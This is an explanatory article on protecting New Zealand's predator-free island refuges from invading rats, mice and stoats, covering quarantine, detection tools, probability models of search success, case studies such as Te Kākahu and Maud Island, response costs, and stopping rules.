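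The DNA also doesn't show whether the mice came by boat or swam. One kayaker is unlikely to have brought so many mice to Adele. They arrived after a heavy seed crop had made mice abundant in the national park opposite, so several may have swum or drifted across. But when mice are abundant, more of them also get into boats and bags, so the timing fits either explanation.

Shipping routes provide stronger evidence for some islands. *The genomic ancestry, landscape genetics and invasion history of introduced mice* reports that mice on Pitt Island, in the remote Chathams, carry a DNA variant that researchers have found on New Zealand's main islands only around Timaru. The main shipping company serving Pitt is based in Timaru. The match suggests that ships carried mice between the two places, though it does not show when or in which direction.

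Some inshore islands get few newcomers. Bradley, Trewick and Morgan-Richards (2017), in *Genetic distinctiveness of the Waikawa Island mouse population*, found that at least four females had founded Waikawa's mouse population, which had since exchanged few genes with the mainland. This makes eradicating the mice more worthwhile, but newcomers could become established more often afterwards, because the resident mice may have been keeping them out.

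### Closed and open refuges

Managers can admit fewer people so that fewer predators are carried in. The Department of Conservation keeps some islands closed to the public and opens others. Tiritiri Matangi, an open island near Auckland, has at least 30,000 visitors a year, and Rangitoto has about 100,000. Tawharanui had about 160,000 in 2011.

Open refuges depend on visitors to check their own belongings. In 2012, researchers surveyed 597 ferry passengers in the Hauraki Gulf, and 70% said they had checked their gear, vehicle or boat for pests. Bassett and colleagues warn that people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and the survey did not establish how consistently they checked. Only 23% had heard of Treasure Islands, the campaign that asks visitors to check. Nobody had surveyed passengers before the campaign started, so there is no baseline for judging whether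 it changed their behaviour.

Even if all 70% had told the truth and every check had worked, the other 30% of visitors would still have arrived unchecked. On Rangitoto, that would be about 30,000 people a year. If each visitor were equally likely to carry a pest, the checks would reduce the risk by 70%, but tripling the number of visitors would bring it back to 90% of its original level.

Visitors also have little personal incentive to check their bags. Someone who finds no mouse sees no benefit from having looked, and if a mouse does get ashore, the damage appears later and affects everyone. Some measures offer a more immediate reward. For example, tourism operators can advertise their Pest Free Warrants.

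The strongest argument for keeping refuges open is that heavily visited islands have stayed free of predators. Bassett and colleagues report that between 2000 and their review, only one incursion in the Hauraki Gulf led to a full reinvasion. Trapping and surveillance account for part of this success, and the record is not enough to determine how much quarantine contributed. Managers were clearing more islands and monitoring them more closely during the same period, so nobody could compare arrivals before and after the campaign.

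Public access also gives people a reason to support a refuge. Volunteers get to see rare wildlife and work with other people, and Bassett and colleagues say restoration projects in the gulf rely heavily on such rewards. A refuge that closed to the public could therefore lose some of the people who help maintain it.

Restricting access to an island reduces the number of bags and boats that staff have to check, but it does not make the island safe. Mice reached Maud despite its restrictions. Restrictions matter most where one intruder can do serious harm before anyone catches it, as the rat on Waikawa did to the shore plovers. A refuge for hardier or more widespread species can accept more visitors if its staff can find and remove intruders quickly.

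Ulva Island, which is open to visitors, still relied on voluntary checks in 2026. The Department of Conservation's *Rat detections on predator free island highlights importance of biosecurity network* (2026) reports that an average of one or two rats reach the island each year, by swimming or in people's gear. After the second incursion of the year, the department asked visitors to check their bags and footwear thoroughly. The main recent improvement it describes is a 2024 upgrade to the trail cameras, which helps staff find rats after they arrive. Bag checks would not stop rats that swim, and the department says that removing rats from neighbouring Stewart Island would greatly reduce the risk.

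### Deliberate release

Quarantine works poorly against people who bring animals in deliberately. People once released rabbits and goats on the gulf's islands as food, and some residents and hunters still value pigs, deer or cats that conservation managers want to remove. Larger mammals that would not normally swim to the islands have also arrived by boat. These animals are hard to overlook, so people probably brought at least some of them knowingly.

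Fenced sanctuaries face the same risk. Innes and colleagues mention people deliberately letting animals in. The person who cut Zealandia's fence in 2020 could also have let one in, intentionally or not.

Disputes over pest control may give someone a motive to bring in predators deliberately. The Otago Daily Times article *DOC staff facing abuse during predator-free work on Stewart Island* describes threats and harassment against staff, contractors and volunteers, which a Department of Conservation director blamed on a "vocal minority". The article reports no release of predators, and most opponents of poisoning have no reason to attempt one, but one person could introduce rats by releasing a single pregnant female.

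The law makes it an offence to move listed pests to the gulf's islands, but officials have to identify the person responsible. DNA can help if the animal came from a distinctive population, as when researchers traced the Rangitoto stoat to the mainland. It is less useful for mice from the northern South Island, which are too genetically alike for researchers to tell precisely where one came from.

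Managers can also reduce the motive for deliberately bringing predators in by negotiating with people who stand to lose something, as the department has promised to do with Stewart Island's deer hunters. Negotiation may not persuade everyone, so managers also need traps and cameras inside the refuge to catch or detect animals however they got there.

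## Searching for intruders and deciding that none is left

The traps and cameras inside a refuge may have to find one animal in hundreds of hectares of forest. Most of these tools come from places full of rats, where a device that half the animals ignore still catches plenty. When there is only one intruder, the device has to work on that particular animal. If searchers find nothing, they have to judge whether the refuge is free of intruders or they have missed one.

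### What each tool misses

The 2008 review by Russell and colleagues explains how each of the common tools can fail to detect rats.

Tracking tunnels are baited, open-ended boxes with an inked card on the floor that records the footprints of any animal that walks through. The ink lasts about four months, but the bait spoils much sooner. Insects, lizards and birds, which are more common where there are no rats, can cover a freshly baited card with their own tracks. Even clear prints often don't show which species of rat made them.

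Chew cards, wax tags and gnaw sticks record tooth marks, which for a rat are paired grooves 2 to 3 mm wide. These devices work only if an animal is hungry enough to check whether they are food. A lone rat on an otherwise rat-free island has plenty to eat, so it may never bite them.

Traps also remove the animal and provide a body to identify. But large Norway rats can pull free of snap traps, and some dig under the cover to reach the bait without stepping on the trap. Peanut butter smeared on tree trunks doesn't put rats off the way boxes and metal do, but someone has to check the smears the next day, and birds and insects eat them too.

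Cameras can record an animal that passes in front of the lens, even if it doesn't enter or bite anything. But on Stewart Island in 2025, trappers caught three cats after the cameras had stopped recording any. Software that picks out animals or recognises species spares staff from sorting through thousands of pictures and can alert them sooner. It can also cause them to miss an intruder, because nobody will look at a picture of a rat that the software has labelled as a bird. Staff can estimate how often this happens by checking a sample of the rejected pictures.

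Trained dogs follow scent and rarely give false alarms, but they can miss a rat if the handler misreads them or works them in the wrong place. In preliminary tests, rat scent in exposed forest lasted no more than a week, so a search with a dog mainly shows whether a rat was there recently. Russell and colleagues consider a dog's accuracy extremely difficult to measure.

DNA from droppings can show an intruder's species and possibly its sex, and can identify the individual if researchers already have its profile. But searchers must first find the droppings and preserve them in ethanol. They can also measure each dropping's length *L* and width *W* in millimetres. If 100*L*/*W*³ averages below 20 over at least five droppings, they can be 95% confident that the droppings came from a Norway rat.

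Some managers combine several tools in a large wooden box that a rat might also nest in. These "rat motels" have had mixed results in the field, depending partly on how often staff service them.

### The rat on Motuhoropapa

In November 2004, researchers from the University of Auckland and the Department of Conservation tested how hard it is to find a single rat they knew was there. James Russell and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2005 as *Intercepting the first rat ashore*.

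The team caught an adult male Norway rat on Pakihi Island in a trap baited with chocolate. According to the Mail & Guardian, they took a DNA sample from its tail, fitted it with a radio collar and released it on a beach on Motuhoropapa. That small island had been free of rats since 2002.

Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005) reports that the researchers tracked the rat for four weeks and then tried to catch it. It avoided their traps and baits, and trained dogs failed to find it. After ten weeks they lost the radio signal.

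Russell and Clout record that the owners of Otata, about 400 m away across open water, then reported signs of a rat. DNA from droppings there matched the sample from the released rat's tail, so the same animal had swum across. A trap baited with fresh penguin meat caught it 18 weeks after its release.

The searchers knew the rat's species and sex and could track it by its collar for the first ten weeks, advantages they would not have in a real incursion. But the rat had already been trapped once, which may have made it warier than one that had just swum ashore. One animal also can't show how often this would happen.

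### Other released rats

Russell, Beaven and colleagues (2008), in *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats*, report the results for this rat and 15 other adult male Norway rats, which researchers released one at a time between 2001 and 2006. They used only males so that an escaped rat could not found a population by itself, and they also sterilised the rats they released on Ulva. The 15 other rats fared as follows:

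| Island | Rats released | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ulva (259 ha) | 9 | Traps or poison killed three within a week. One moved into a building and avoided extra traps for at least two months. Two lost their collars and may have died in traps later. A weka helped kill one, one drowned and one disappeared. |
| Motuhoropapa (9.5 ha) | 4 | Traps caught two within about five days. One avoided the traps but ate poison. One died on release. |
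| Goat Island (9.3 ha) | 2 | One swam to the mainland, and the other probably did too. |

Within the target of 14 days, searchers intercepted only about half of the 13 rats that the team counted as successfully released. Russell, Clout and Towns had earlier reported in *Early detection and eradication of invading rats* (2007) that complete coverage of an island gave close to 100% interception. That is fair only if it includes rats that took weeks to catch and needed a change of method. The first rat escaped from an island that searchers could cover completely.

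The rat that ate poison on Motuhoropapa shows why lures can fail. It weighed 328 g at release and 441 g when the dogs found its body 49 days later, so it had no need to take risks for food. Because the rats readily ate peanut butter from tree trunks but avoided traps and detection devices, the researchers think they were wary of the devices rather than the bait.

Rats often avoid unfamiliar objects in a familiar place (neophobia). Everything is unfamiliar to a newly arrived rat, so an existing trap is less likely to stand out. On the two northern islands, the researchers let the rats settle for three or four weeks before trying to catch them, which probably made them harder to catch. Permanent networks did better overall than searches that began after the rats had settled, and the researchers recommend installing devices before any rat arrives.

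On Goat Island, one rat whose collar had failed marked six of 15 tracking tunnels and five of 15 wax tags about a month after its release. The researchers then searched for two weeks with traps, poison and dogs and found no further sign of it. With no other evidence that it had gone, they presumed it had swum the short distance to the mainland.

### The chance of detecting one animal

Planners can calculate how likely a network of devices is to detect an intruder. Let *g* be the chance that one device detects the animal on one night. The chance that the device misses it is 1 − *g*. If all the device-nights are independent, the chance that *k* of them miss it is (1 − *g*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one detection is:

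1 − (1 − *g*)^*k*

The grid on Motuhoropapa had 17 traps, which gives 119 device-nights in a week. If *g* were 2%, the chance of catching a rat in that week would be 91%.

This calculation gives every rat the same chance of entering a device. The next table shows what happens if one rat in ten avoids all of them and *g* is 2% for the others:

| Device-nights | All rats equally detectable | One rat in ten avoids every device |
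|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 57% |
| 119 | 91% | 82% |
| 200 | 98% | 88% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The chance in the last column never rises above 90%, however long the search lasts. An animal has to come across a device and then enter it, and adding devices helps only with the first step. Russell, Clout and Towns think entry is probably the more important step, because invading rats usually roam widely.

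The interception times fit a constant daily chance of capture, but this is weak evidence that all rats are equally easy to catch. The researchers tested only 12 rats, leaving out the first one on Motuhoropapa because they had searched for it with a different system. Among all the rats intercepted, the average time was 13.8 days and the median was 4.5 days. If every rat had the same daily chance of capture, an average of 13.8 days would imply a median of nearly ten. The gap could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if most rats were easy to catch and a few were very hard.

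Device-nights are often not independent either. Heavy rain can spoil the bait in many traps at once. If a rat lives in a gully with no devices, they will all miss it for the same reason. If a bird sets off a trap on the second night after a monthly check, the trap provides two useful nights instead of 30.

### How finding nothing becomes evidence

The more likely a search is to find an animal that is present, the stronger the evidence of absence when it finds nothing. Suppose 1,000 similar islands each have a 20% chance of having a rat, and searchers detect 90% of the rats that are present. About 200 islands have a rat, and the searchers miss it on about 20 of them. They also find nothing on the roughly 800 islands without rats. Of the 820 or so islands where they find nothing, about 2.4% still have a rat.

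In general, if *p* is the chance of a rat before the search and *S* is the search's sensitivity, meaning its chance of detecting a rat that is present, the remaining chance is:

*p*(1 − *S*) / (1 − *pS*)

The starting chance, *p*, matters as much as the search. A *p* of 20% is close to the failure rate of mouse eradications on New Zealand islands. If someone has just found fresh droppings and *p* is 80%, the same unsuccessful search leaves a 29% chance that the animal is still there.

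A second search with the same sensitivity would reduce 2.4% to about 0.25%, but only if the two searches missed rats for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that 20 of the 200 rats avoid every trap. More trapping would never catch those 20, so the chance that a rat remained could not fall below 2.4%. If searchers then used a dog that could find 80% of the trap-shy rats, they would miss only four, and the chance would fall to 0.5%. Changing the method can therefore be more useful than continuing the same search.

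The sensitivity of a detection network is hard to measure. Russell, Beaven and colleagues recommend testing this by releasing collared rats soon after an eradication, before managers bring back vulnerable species. Even that gives only a rough estimate, because researchers would have to release 29 rats and detect every one to be 95% confident that the network detects at least 90% of rats.

The success rate of past responses can depend heavily on whether an absence of further sign counts as success. In the 2008 review, searchers recovered a body in only five of the 14 responses that used poison, but the successes rise to ten if they include responses after which nobody saw further sign. Across all responses using traps or bait stations, managers considered ten successful only because they saw no further sign. Rats turned up again on two of those islands within three years. Some may have been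 new arrivals, but the reviewers think the original rats had probably evaded detection.

### Waiting two years or searching at once

The traditional two-year wait after an eradication lets any survivors breed until there are enough of them to find easily. On Frégate, a 210 ha island in the Seychelles, rats spread across the whole island within 26 months of an incursion. A search with a 10% chance of detecting any one rat has a 99.5% chance of detecting at least one of 50, assuming the chances are independent.

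Managers who wait two years to search miss the period when there are few survivors to kill. *Editor's Choice 54:1* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2017) points out that if they find rats then, they may have to repeat the whole eradication. An early search could find the survivors while traps or local poisoning might still be enough.

Researchers tried a faster method on Isabel Island, an 82 ha island off Mexico. Before the bait drop, they repeatedly caught and released ship rats to measure how far the rats ranged and how easily searchers could detect them. They used these measurements to model the later surveys. *Rapid assessment of rat eradication after aerial baiting* reports that, after two surveys without a rat, the modelled probability of success was above 99%. Managers could reach such an estimate within weeks.

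The 99% chance of success assumes that any remaining rats behave like the ones the researchers measured, which came from an established population. A survivor may behave differently. It may have lived through the bait drop precisely because it avoids unfamiliar food, and it now has the island's food to itself.

New Zealand's managers have similar tools. The University of Auckland hosts an online model called rapid eradication assessment. Users enter an island's outline, device positions, dogs' search routes and monitoring results. In *Rapid eradication assessment (REA)*, Kim, Corson and colleagues (2020) applied the model to a rat incursion and found that adding a trained dog improved the estimated probability of absence, though this result depends on the figure they used for the dog's sensitivity. *Knowing when to walk away*, by Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research, describes another online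 tool. The institute trained 25 people from pest-control agencies and projects to use it in 2019.

On Goat Island in 2005, Russell and colleagues used a trained dog and its handler to confirm within three months that the ship rats had gone. If they had waited two years to check, they would have found the rats that had reinvaded by then and might have concluded that the eradication had failed.

### Telling survivors from newcomers

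If rats on a cleared island are survivors, managers need to improve the eradication method. If they are newcomers, the method worked but managers need better defences. Geneticists can often tell the two apart if someone kept tissue samples from the original population.

For each genetic marker, researchers calculate how likely the new rat's variants would be in the island's original population and in nearby populations it could have come from. If a rat's variants at each of four independent markers are three times as common on the mainland as they were on the island, the combined evidence favours a mainland origin by 3⁴, or 81, to 1.

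Pearl Island, which covers 512 ha and lies 225 m off Stewart Island, was the first island in the world where managers tried to eradicate all three invasive rat species at once. Nine months later they found rats again. In *Survivors or reinvaders?*, Russell, Miller and colleagues compared the rats' DNA and concluded that all of them had probably come from Stewart Island. The eradication had worked, but rats were swimming across much more often than expected.

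DNA can also indicate that some animals survived an eradication attempt. On Henderson Island in the South Pacific, someone saw a rat seven months after a 2011 bait drop, and the population then recovered. Geneticists ruled out a new introduction, so the rats must have descended from survivors.

The method works only if the populations differ enough genetically, as the Goat Island and mainland rats did. One rat caught on the island in 2005, a scarred pregnant female in poor condition, had DNA closer to that of the mainland rats and had probably arrived recently. If many migrants had mixed with the island's rats, geneticists would have struggled to tell survivors from newcomers.

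The timing of a discovery is much weaker evidence. Two years after an attempt to eradicate rats from Australia's Lord Howe Island, people caught a male and a pregnant female. ACAP's *Two rats caught on Lord Howe Island two years after eradication attempt* reports the island board's preliminary view that the rats had probably arrived from the mainland, perhaps in cargo. The board still planned genetic tests, because two years without a sighting didn't rule out survivors.

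### Spacing the devices and choosing when to stop

Managers space devices according to how far the animal moves. If the gaps are wider than its home range, the animal may never come across a device, which is why a 50 m grid can miss mice. But halving the spacing requires four times as many devices. A 500 ha island needs about 500 devices at 100 m spacing and about 2,000 at 50 m.

The 2008 review recommends one or two devices per hectare for invading rats, spaced 70 to 100 m apart. Older advice for shipwrecks was to set devices on a 30 m grid within 200 m of the landing place. One rat on Ulva moved 1,250 m from its release site, so a small, dense grid could easily have missed it. Crowding an area with new devices may also make a rat warier.

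Simulations of searches for survivors led to somewhat different advice. Predator Free NZ's *Rapid eradication assessment* reports that device spacing considerably affected the estimated probability of success only below 60 m. This suggests that reducing the spacing from 100 m to 80 m would achieve little, while reducing it from 60 m to 30 m could help. The two recommendations are for different situations, because a survivor may stay in a small home range while a new arrival roams. If an animal avoids devices, adding more may help less than the simulations predict.

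The simulations also suggested that 15 to 20 nights of monitoring was best, and that waiting more than a year before starting barely improved the estimate. For routine surveillance against new arrivals, the 2008 review recommends checks at least every six months. That gives searchers one or two more chances to find a rat they missed the first time, before its descendants fill the island.

Many eradication programmes decide when to stop using ad hoc rules, according to *Invasive species eradication*. The alternative is to compare the cost of another search with the cost of being wrong. Let *q* be the remaining chance that an animal is present, *S* the sensitivity of the next search, *L* the loss that finding the animal now would prevent, and *C* the cost of the search. Another search is worthwhile if:

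*qSL* > *C*

For example, a one-week response on Motuhoropapa cost about NZ$1,420 in the mid-2000s. If such a search has a 50% chance of finding the rat and a missed rat would cause $100,000 of damage, searching again is worthwhile while *q* is above 2.8%. After the search in the earlier example, *q* was 2.4%, so the team could stop. If the damage would be $1 million, the team should continue until *q* falls below 0.28%. The loss of an irreplaceable bird population has no obvious price, so managers protecting one have to choose a cut-off directly, and it should be very low.

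Managers should set the cut-off before the search begins, when nobody is tired of searching yet. They also need to gather the necessary data early. *Quantitative decision support for eradication*, a primer for eradication managers, lists confirming absence as the last of four phases, but on Isabel Island the researchers had to measure the rats' movements before the bait drop killed them.

A declaration that an island has no rats also goes out of date. If an average of one rat a year reaches the island, the chance that a new one has arrived since the search rises to 2.4% after nine days. From then on, a rat on the island is more likely to be a new arrival than one that the search missed.

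## Responding when a predator gets in

When staff find an intruder, they have to remove it before it breeds, or at least before its young spread across the refuge. At Tawharanui, the fenced peninsula north of Auckland, staff learned of every stoat and weasel by finding it dead in a permanent trap. They still searched more intensively for at least a month each time, in case there were others.

If the intruders have started to breed, Tawharanui's staff work through four phases:

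1. Find the animals and work out how far they have spread.
2. Contain them within that area.
3. Eradicate every animal inside it.
4. Withdraw the extra staff and devices, and review what happened.

The phases can overlap, and one device can serve in several of them. A tracking tunnel can later hold a snap trap or poison, and rats that already know the tunnel are less likely to avoid it.

### The ship rats at Tawharanui

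In December 2007, during a routine monthly check of the tracking tunnels, staff found signs of rats at three places. They responded at each one and caught ship rats at two. A month later there was no further sign at two of the places, but staff were still catching rats at the third, including juveniles, which meant rats were breeding inside the fence.

Staff enlarged the response area four times, until it covered about 240 ha, nearly half the sanctuary. It probably grew so large because rats kept moving outwards and staff took time to detect them.

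The managers were less concerned about rats in the known, contained area than about any that had spread beyond it, which could start another colony. They therefore drew the boundary cautiously and treated land as rat-free only if searches supported that. They also checked the permanent devices across the rest of the sanctuary more intensively.

Genetic tests on the 36 carcasses that staff recovered suggested that several rats had got in and that some had then bred. The evidence is limited because there were no earlier samples for comparison, rats from the same neighbourhood might already have been related when they got in, and many poisoned rats were probably never found. But if several rats founded the population, killing one mother would not have ended the invasion. Staff eventually removed the whole population.

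### A breeding female at Brook Waimārama

In 2019 a ship rat bred inside the Brook Waimārama Sanctuary, a fenced valley in Nelson. *Spatial distribution of probable ship rat reinvaders in a pest-fenced ecosanctuary* (Nathan, Schadewinkel and Mulgan, 2025) describes how the managers responded. The sanctuary had 2,420 tracking tunnels and 305 permanent trap boxes in 690 ha. Staff found rat prints twice in April, then nothing for more than three months. On 28 July they found a young rat in a trap, and by mid-September they had caught 11 more.

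The pattern of captures led the managers to suspect that the rats had one mother. On 17 September workers spread brodifacoum by hand over 3.5 ha around where they thought she was living. Eighteen days later, a field worker found the body of a female that had recently given birth and had avoided the traps for months. DNA showed that 12 of the other rats were probably her offspring, from two or three litters with at least two fathers.

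Her young had spread over at least 59 ha, but staff caught eight of the 12 within 200 m of where she died. Poisoning a small area worked because the traps were already catching the young that wandered, and the bait reached a mother who may have seldom left her nest area. Staff occasionally found signs of rats elsewhere until January 2020, then found none for two years. Nathan and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the rats descended from survivors of the 2017 eradication, but they think new arrivals are more likely.

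### How long before an intruder breeds

Female stoats are almost always pregnant. They give birth in spring, and within weeks males mate with the mothers and with their daughters, which are still in the nest. The embryos stay dormant for about nine months, so a female that swims to an island in summer, autumn or winter is already carrying the next spring's litter. If she arrives in January, searchers have until about October to catch her before she gives birth, but if she arrives in September they may have only a few weeks.

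Staff have less time to respond to mice. Oyston, Horn and Murphy (2022), in *A trial on Te Pākeka/Maud Island for reducing aerial baiting sow-rates*, write that staff are very unlikely to find one pregnant mouse along Maud Island's 13 km of coast before she gives birth. A simple calculation supports this. A mouse's pregnancy lasts about 20 days, so a mouse that arrives pregnant has on average ten days left. If staff check their devices every 30 days, they will find only about a third of such mice before they give birth, even if the devices never miss one.

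Staff still have time to respond after an invading mouse gives birth, because the young need several weeks before they can breed, but long gaps between checks use up that time. Tweed (2026), in *Tarapuruhi Bushy Park*, reports that three rats got into that fenced sanctuary near Whanganui, where staff set about 600 tracking tunnels every quarter. A ship rat can give birth and wean a litter in three months, so a sanctuary with quarterly surveys also needs traps or cameras running between surveys.

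The Otago Daily Times' *Doc responding after rat found in sanctuary, it says* reports that rats established a breeding population on Ulva Island in 2023. The Department of Conservation later upgraded its cameras there, and says that before the upgrade a new rat could have gone undetected for up to four weeks. After removing the rats, the department also more than doubled the number of ground traps and laid out bait stations on a 100 m grid.

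### The stoat on Te Kākahu

Te Kākahu, or Chalky Island, covers 514 ha in Fiordland and had been free of stoats since 1999. People on a field trip saw stoat footprints there on 30 August 2022, according to the Department of Conservation's *DOC responds to predator incursions on two Fiordland islands* (2022). The island had about 30 kākāpō, as well as little spotted kiwi, saddlebacks, mohua (a small yellow-headed forest bird) and a skink found nowhere else.

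Brad Windust and a stoat-detecting dog searched the island in September. The Department of Conservation's *Stoat Incursion Report Chalky Island* (2022) lists 25 droppings, three dens and a food cache. Windust thought this was too much for one stoat. According to the NZ Herald, he feared that a female had arrived and given birth the year before, and warned that any pregnant females would soon be denning. In that case, he wrote, the department would have to evacuate the island's rare birds and lizards. But DNA from the droppings indicated a single male, according to the department's *Persistence pays off with Te Kākahu-O-Tamatea stoat caught* (2023).

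The team used 256 trap boxes and 36 cameras. The cameras repeatedly filmed the stoat investigating traps without going in. Staff tried fake dens, mirrors, recorded calls and the scents of otters and meerkats. The stoat disappeared from the cameras for five weeks in November and December. In late January Windust found fresh droppings on the frame of the solar panels beside the staff hut, and the team set traps at that spot because the stoat seemed to play there. On 20 April 2023, 233 days after the first footprints, staff found it dead in one of those traps.

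It was lucky that the stoat was male. A pregnant female present in August would probably have given birth around October, and her daughters would also have been pregnant by the time this stoat was caught six months later.

The department might have ended the hunt sooner with poison. In early reports, it rated poison more likely to succeed than trapping, but slower to arrange and more expensive. Staff first had to find out whether kākāpō would eat the bait, so they planned the poisoning for July 2023, more than ten months after the first footprints. That delay was tolerable only because DNA had shown that the stoat was probably alone and could not breed. The team found no evidence that it had killed a kākāpō, although its droppings contained what looked like mohua feathers.

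### What the half-million dollars covered

The response to this one stoat cost NZ$483,260. Nick James, reporting for RNZ from parliamentary documents, described this as the cost from detection to capture. But the Department of Conservation's *Incident Status Report Summary* (2022), a series of updates that continued into 2023, recorded much lower spending at the time of the capture:

| Date | Estimated cost to date |
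|---|---|
| 26 October 2022 | NZ$14,172 |
| 8 November 2022 | NZ$80,715 |
| 17 January 2023 | NZ$124,368 |
| 24 April 2023, four days after the capture | NZ$222,295 |
| 20 July 2023 | NZ$317,600 |

The NZ Herald's account fits these figures better. It says the final bill included five searches after the capture to confirm that no stoats remained, and that more than a third of the total paid for helicopter flights. Some invoices probably reached the accounts late, so the April figure may be too low. Even so, more than half of the money seems to have been spent on work done after the stoat was dead. If the budget had ended at the capture, the department could not have known whether there was another stoat.

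The department spent about NZ$210,000 more on surveillance systems and biosecurity planning to protect the island from later arrivals, bringing the total to about NZ$693,000.

The New Zealand Taxpayers' Union, a pressure group, asked whether the department had used missiles. Aaron Fleming, a director at the department, told CTV News that failing to catch the stoat would have cost millions, because staff would have had to fly the kākāpō off the island and had nowhere else to put them. Avoiding that cost is a good reason to respond, but it doesn't show that this response was efficient.

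Much of the expense came from the island's remoteness. Predator Free Wellington's *2023 24 impact report* says the organisation's response to a stoat on the city's Miramar Peninsula cost 3% as much as the response on Chalky Island. If that comparison uses the NZ$483,260 figure, the Wellington response cost about NZ$14,500.

### Keeping people and equipment ready

The Te Kākahu team was short of people more than traps. According to the status reports, very few trappers and dog handlers were available, and the incident team of more than 20 people changed every two weeks. One complete changeover took two days. Camera pictures and trap records came in faster than staff could process them, which limited what the technical advisers could recommend. Managers later asked people to stay for at least six weeks, and then for two months.

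The shortage grew worse when rats turned up on Resolution Island, also in Fiordland. The Department of Conservation's *Fiordland island predator incursion response in full swing* (2022) describes staff from across the country supporting both responses. In March 2023 the managers cancelled a trip to Te Kākahu because they needed its staff to follow up reports of rodents on Resolution, and they warned that they could not respond effectively to an incursion anywhere else. Work on a neighbouring islet stopped for a time because nobody had safety-checked the rope staff needed to climb onto it.

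Incursions overlap more often than the rate at a single site suggests. If one team protects ten islands, and each has an incursion every five years on average, the team will face two a year. During an eight-month hunt on one island, the chance of at least one more incursion somewhere is about 74%. A team with enough people for only one response will therefore often be too busy to deal with the next. James Russell told RNZ that stoats reached Rangitoto and Motutapu four times in 2021.

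Permanent traps reduce the number of emergencies. In September 2025, a stoat that had apparently swum to Blumine Island, in the Marlborough Sounds, died in one of the island's permanent traps, according to the Department of Conservation's *Stoat intruder caught on predator-free Ōruawairua/Blumine Island* (2025). Keeping equipment in storage instead saves on maintenance, but the intruder settles in while managers put the equipment out. Storage also doesn't solve a shortage of dog handlers.

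### The mice of Maud Island

Mice have reached Maud Island at least three times. In 2006 the ranger killed one while turning compost, and several weeks of searching found no others. By the time staff discovered the next arrival, in October 2013, a dog was detecting mice in several parts of the island. Trapping around the buildings was no longer enough, so the department baited the whole island in winter 2014.

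In June 2018, despite tighter quarantine and more detection devices, rangers found another mouse. They also found mouse prints on tracking cards they had already collected from several places. The ages of the mice they caught suggested that the first had arrived by about November 2017. Rodent dogs had searched the island that month and again in February and March 2018 without finding any.

Chew cards were also much less useful than they seemed. Staff later compared 166 chew cards with 166 tracking tunnels for a month while mice were living on the island. The tunnels had a detection rate of 100% and the chew cards only 2%. Before the invasion, staff had checked chew cards every two months along the whole track network, and many of those checks were almost useless for detecting mice. Weka also disturbed the devices.

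The new mice were genetically distinct from the earlier population and closest to those on the mainland to the west. Nobody lives permanently on Maud and boats need a permit to land, so Oyston and colleagues think the mice probably swam or drifted about 900 m, which better quarantine could not have prevented.

The department used the second eradication to test a lower bait rate. In June and July 2019 it dropped bait twice at 4 kg/ha, which is half the usual rate and the rate it plans to use on Auckland Island. The mice disappeared, and using less bait cut the project's cost by about 12%. The trial was an easier test than Auckland Island will be, because the weather was excellent and the mice had stopped breeding.

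### A simple model of holding a refuge

A refuge can have many incursions and still hold, if few of them lead to a breeding population. Let λ again be the average number of incursions a year, and let *e* be the chance that any one of them becomes a breeding population. On average, λ*e* breeding populations will then start each year. If they start independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none in *T* years is:

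exp(−λ*eT*)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and *e* is only the chance of establishment.

Excluding cats, Tawharanui had about 25 incidents in five years, and one led to an established population. That gives λ = 5 and *e* = 1/25, or 0.04. The chance of going ten years without an establishment is exp(−2), or about 14%. The next table compares this with other combinations:

| Incursions a year | Chance that each establishes | Chance of holding ten years |
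|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 14% |
| 2.5 | 4% | 37% |
| 5 | 2% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

Halving the number of incursions helps as much as halving the chance that each one establishes. A site with one incursion a decade, where one in ten establishes, does as well as a site like Tawharanui where only one in 500 does. A site with frequent incursions therefore needs a far better response system than a remote one.

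The 14% is very uncertain because it depends on a single event. One establishment in five years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in 200 years to slightly more than one a year. The chance of holding for ten years could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to 95%. Counting the incidents more accurately would not help, because 5 × 0.04 is one establishment divided by five years. If staff had missed another 25 arrivals that died out, λ would double and *e* would halve, so the forecast would not change.

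The 4% figure also combines very different species. At Tawharanui, ship rats established in one of at least six incidents, or about 17%, while no predator established in the other 19. On Maud, mice established after two of their three known arrivals, although others may have died out unnoticed. A planner with enough data should estimate λ*e* separately for each species and add the results. The separate estimates also show which species most needs a better response.

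In the model, an establishment is a failure even if staff later reverse it, as they did at Tawharanui. If they can reverse a share *r* of establishments, the chance of avoiding a permanent one is exp(−λ*e*(1 − *r*)*T*). With *r* at 90%, Tawharanui's chance over ten years would rise from 14% to 82%. But one reversal out of one is no evidence for a figure as high as 90%, and even a temporary population can do permanent harm, as on Big South Cape, where the wren did not return after the rats were removed.

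### When to stop and when to give up

Managers have used quite different stopping rules:

| Response | Condition for standing down |
|---|---|
| Tawharanui, any intruder | At least one month without new sign |
| Te Kākahu, stoat | Nothing in traps or on cameras, and three clear dog checks four to six weeks apart |
| Motutapu, rat, 2024 | No sightings after it took poison, and a clear dog search |
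| Maud, mice, 2014 | Two years since the last dead mouse |
| Maud, mice, 2019 | About six months of monitoring, with two dog searches |

The two-year rule for Maud comes from the Department of Conservation's *Maud Island predator-free again* (2016). After the 2019 bait drops, Oyston and colleagues used rapid eradication assessment to test whether a shorter wait was enough. Four months after the second drop, the chance of success was above 99% in 53% of their simulations, but in only 10% without the dog searches.

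On Te Kākahu, the managers noted in January 2023 that they needed a rule for when to stop, but they did not choose one until after the capture. At first they wanted about six weeks between dog checks, but by July they accepted four to six. Changing a rule during a response is risky because tired staff have a reason to relax it. The change probably did no harm here, because they kept searching after the third clear check on the island. A dog had found stoat droppings on the neighbouring islet, so they could not yet treat the whole group as clear.

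On Motutapu, near Auckland, staff never recovered the body of an invading rat. The Department of Conservation reports that the rat ignored every trap and lure they tried, including rat bedding and recordings of rats. Local Matters' *Last rat standing* reports that cameras filmed it taking poison over four days in August and did not record it again after the 8th. A dog then searched the island and found nothing. This is much better evidence that the rat died than a lack of sightings alone, because the poison would probably have killed it.

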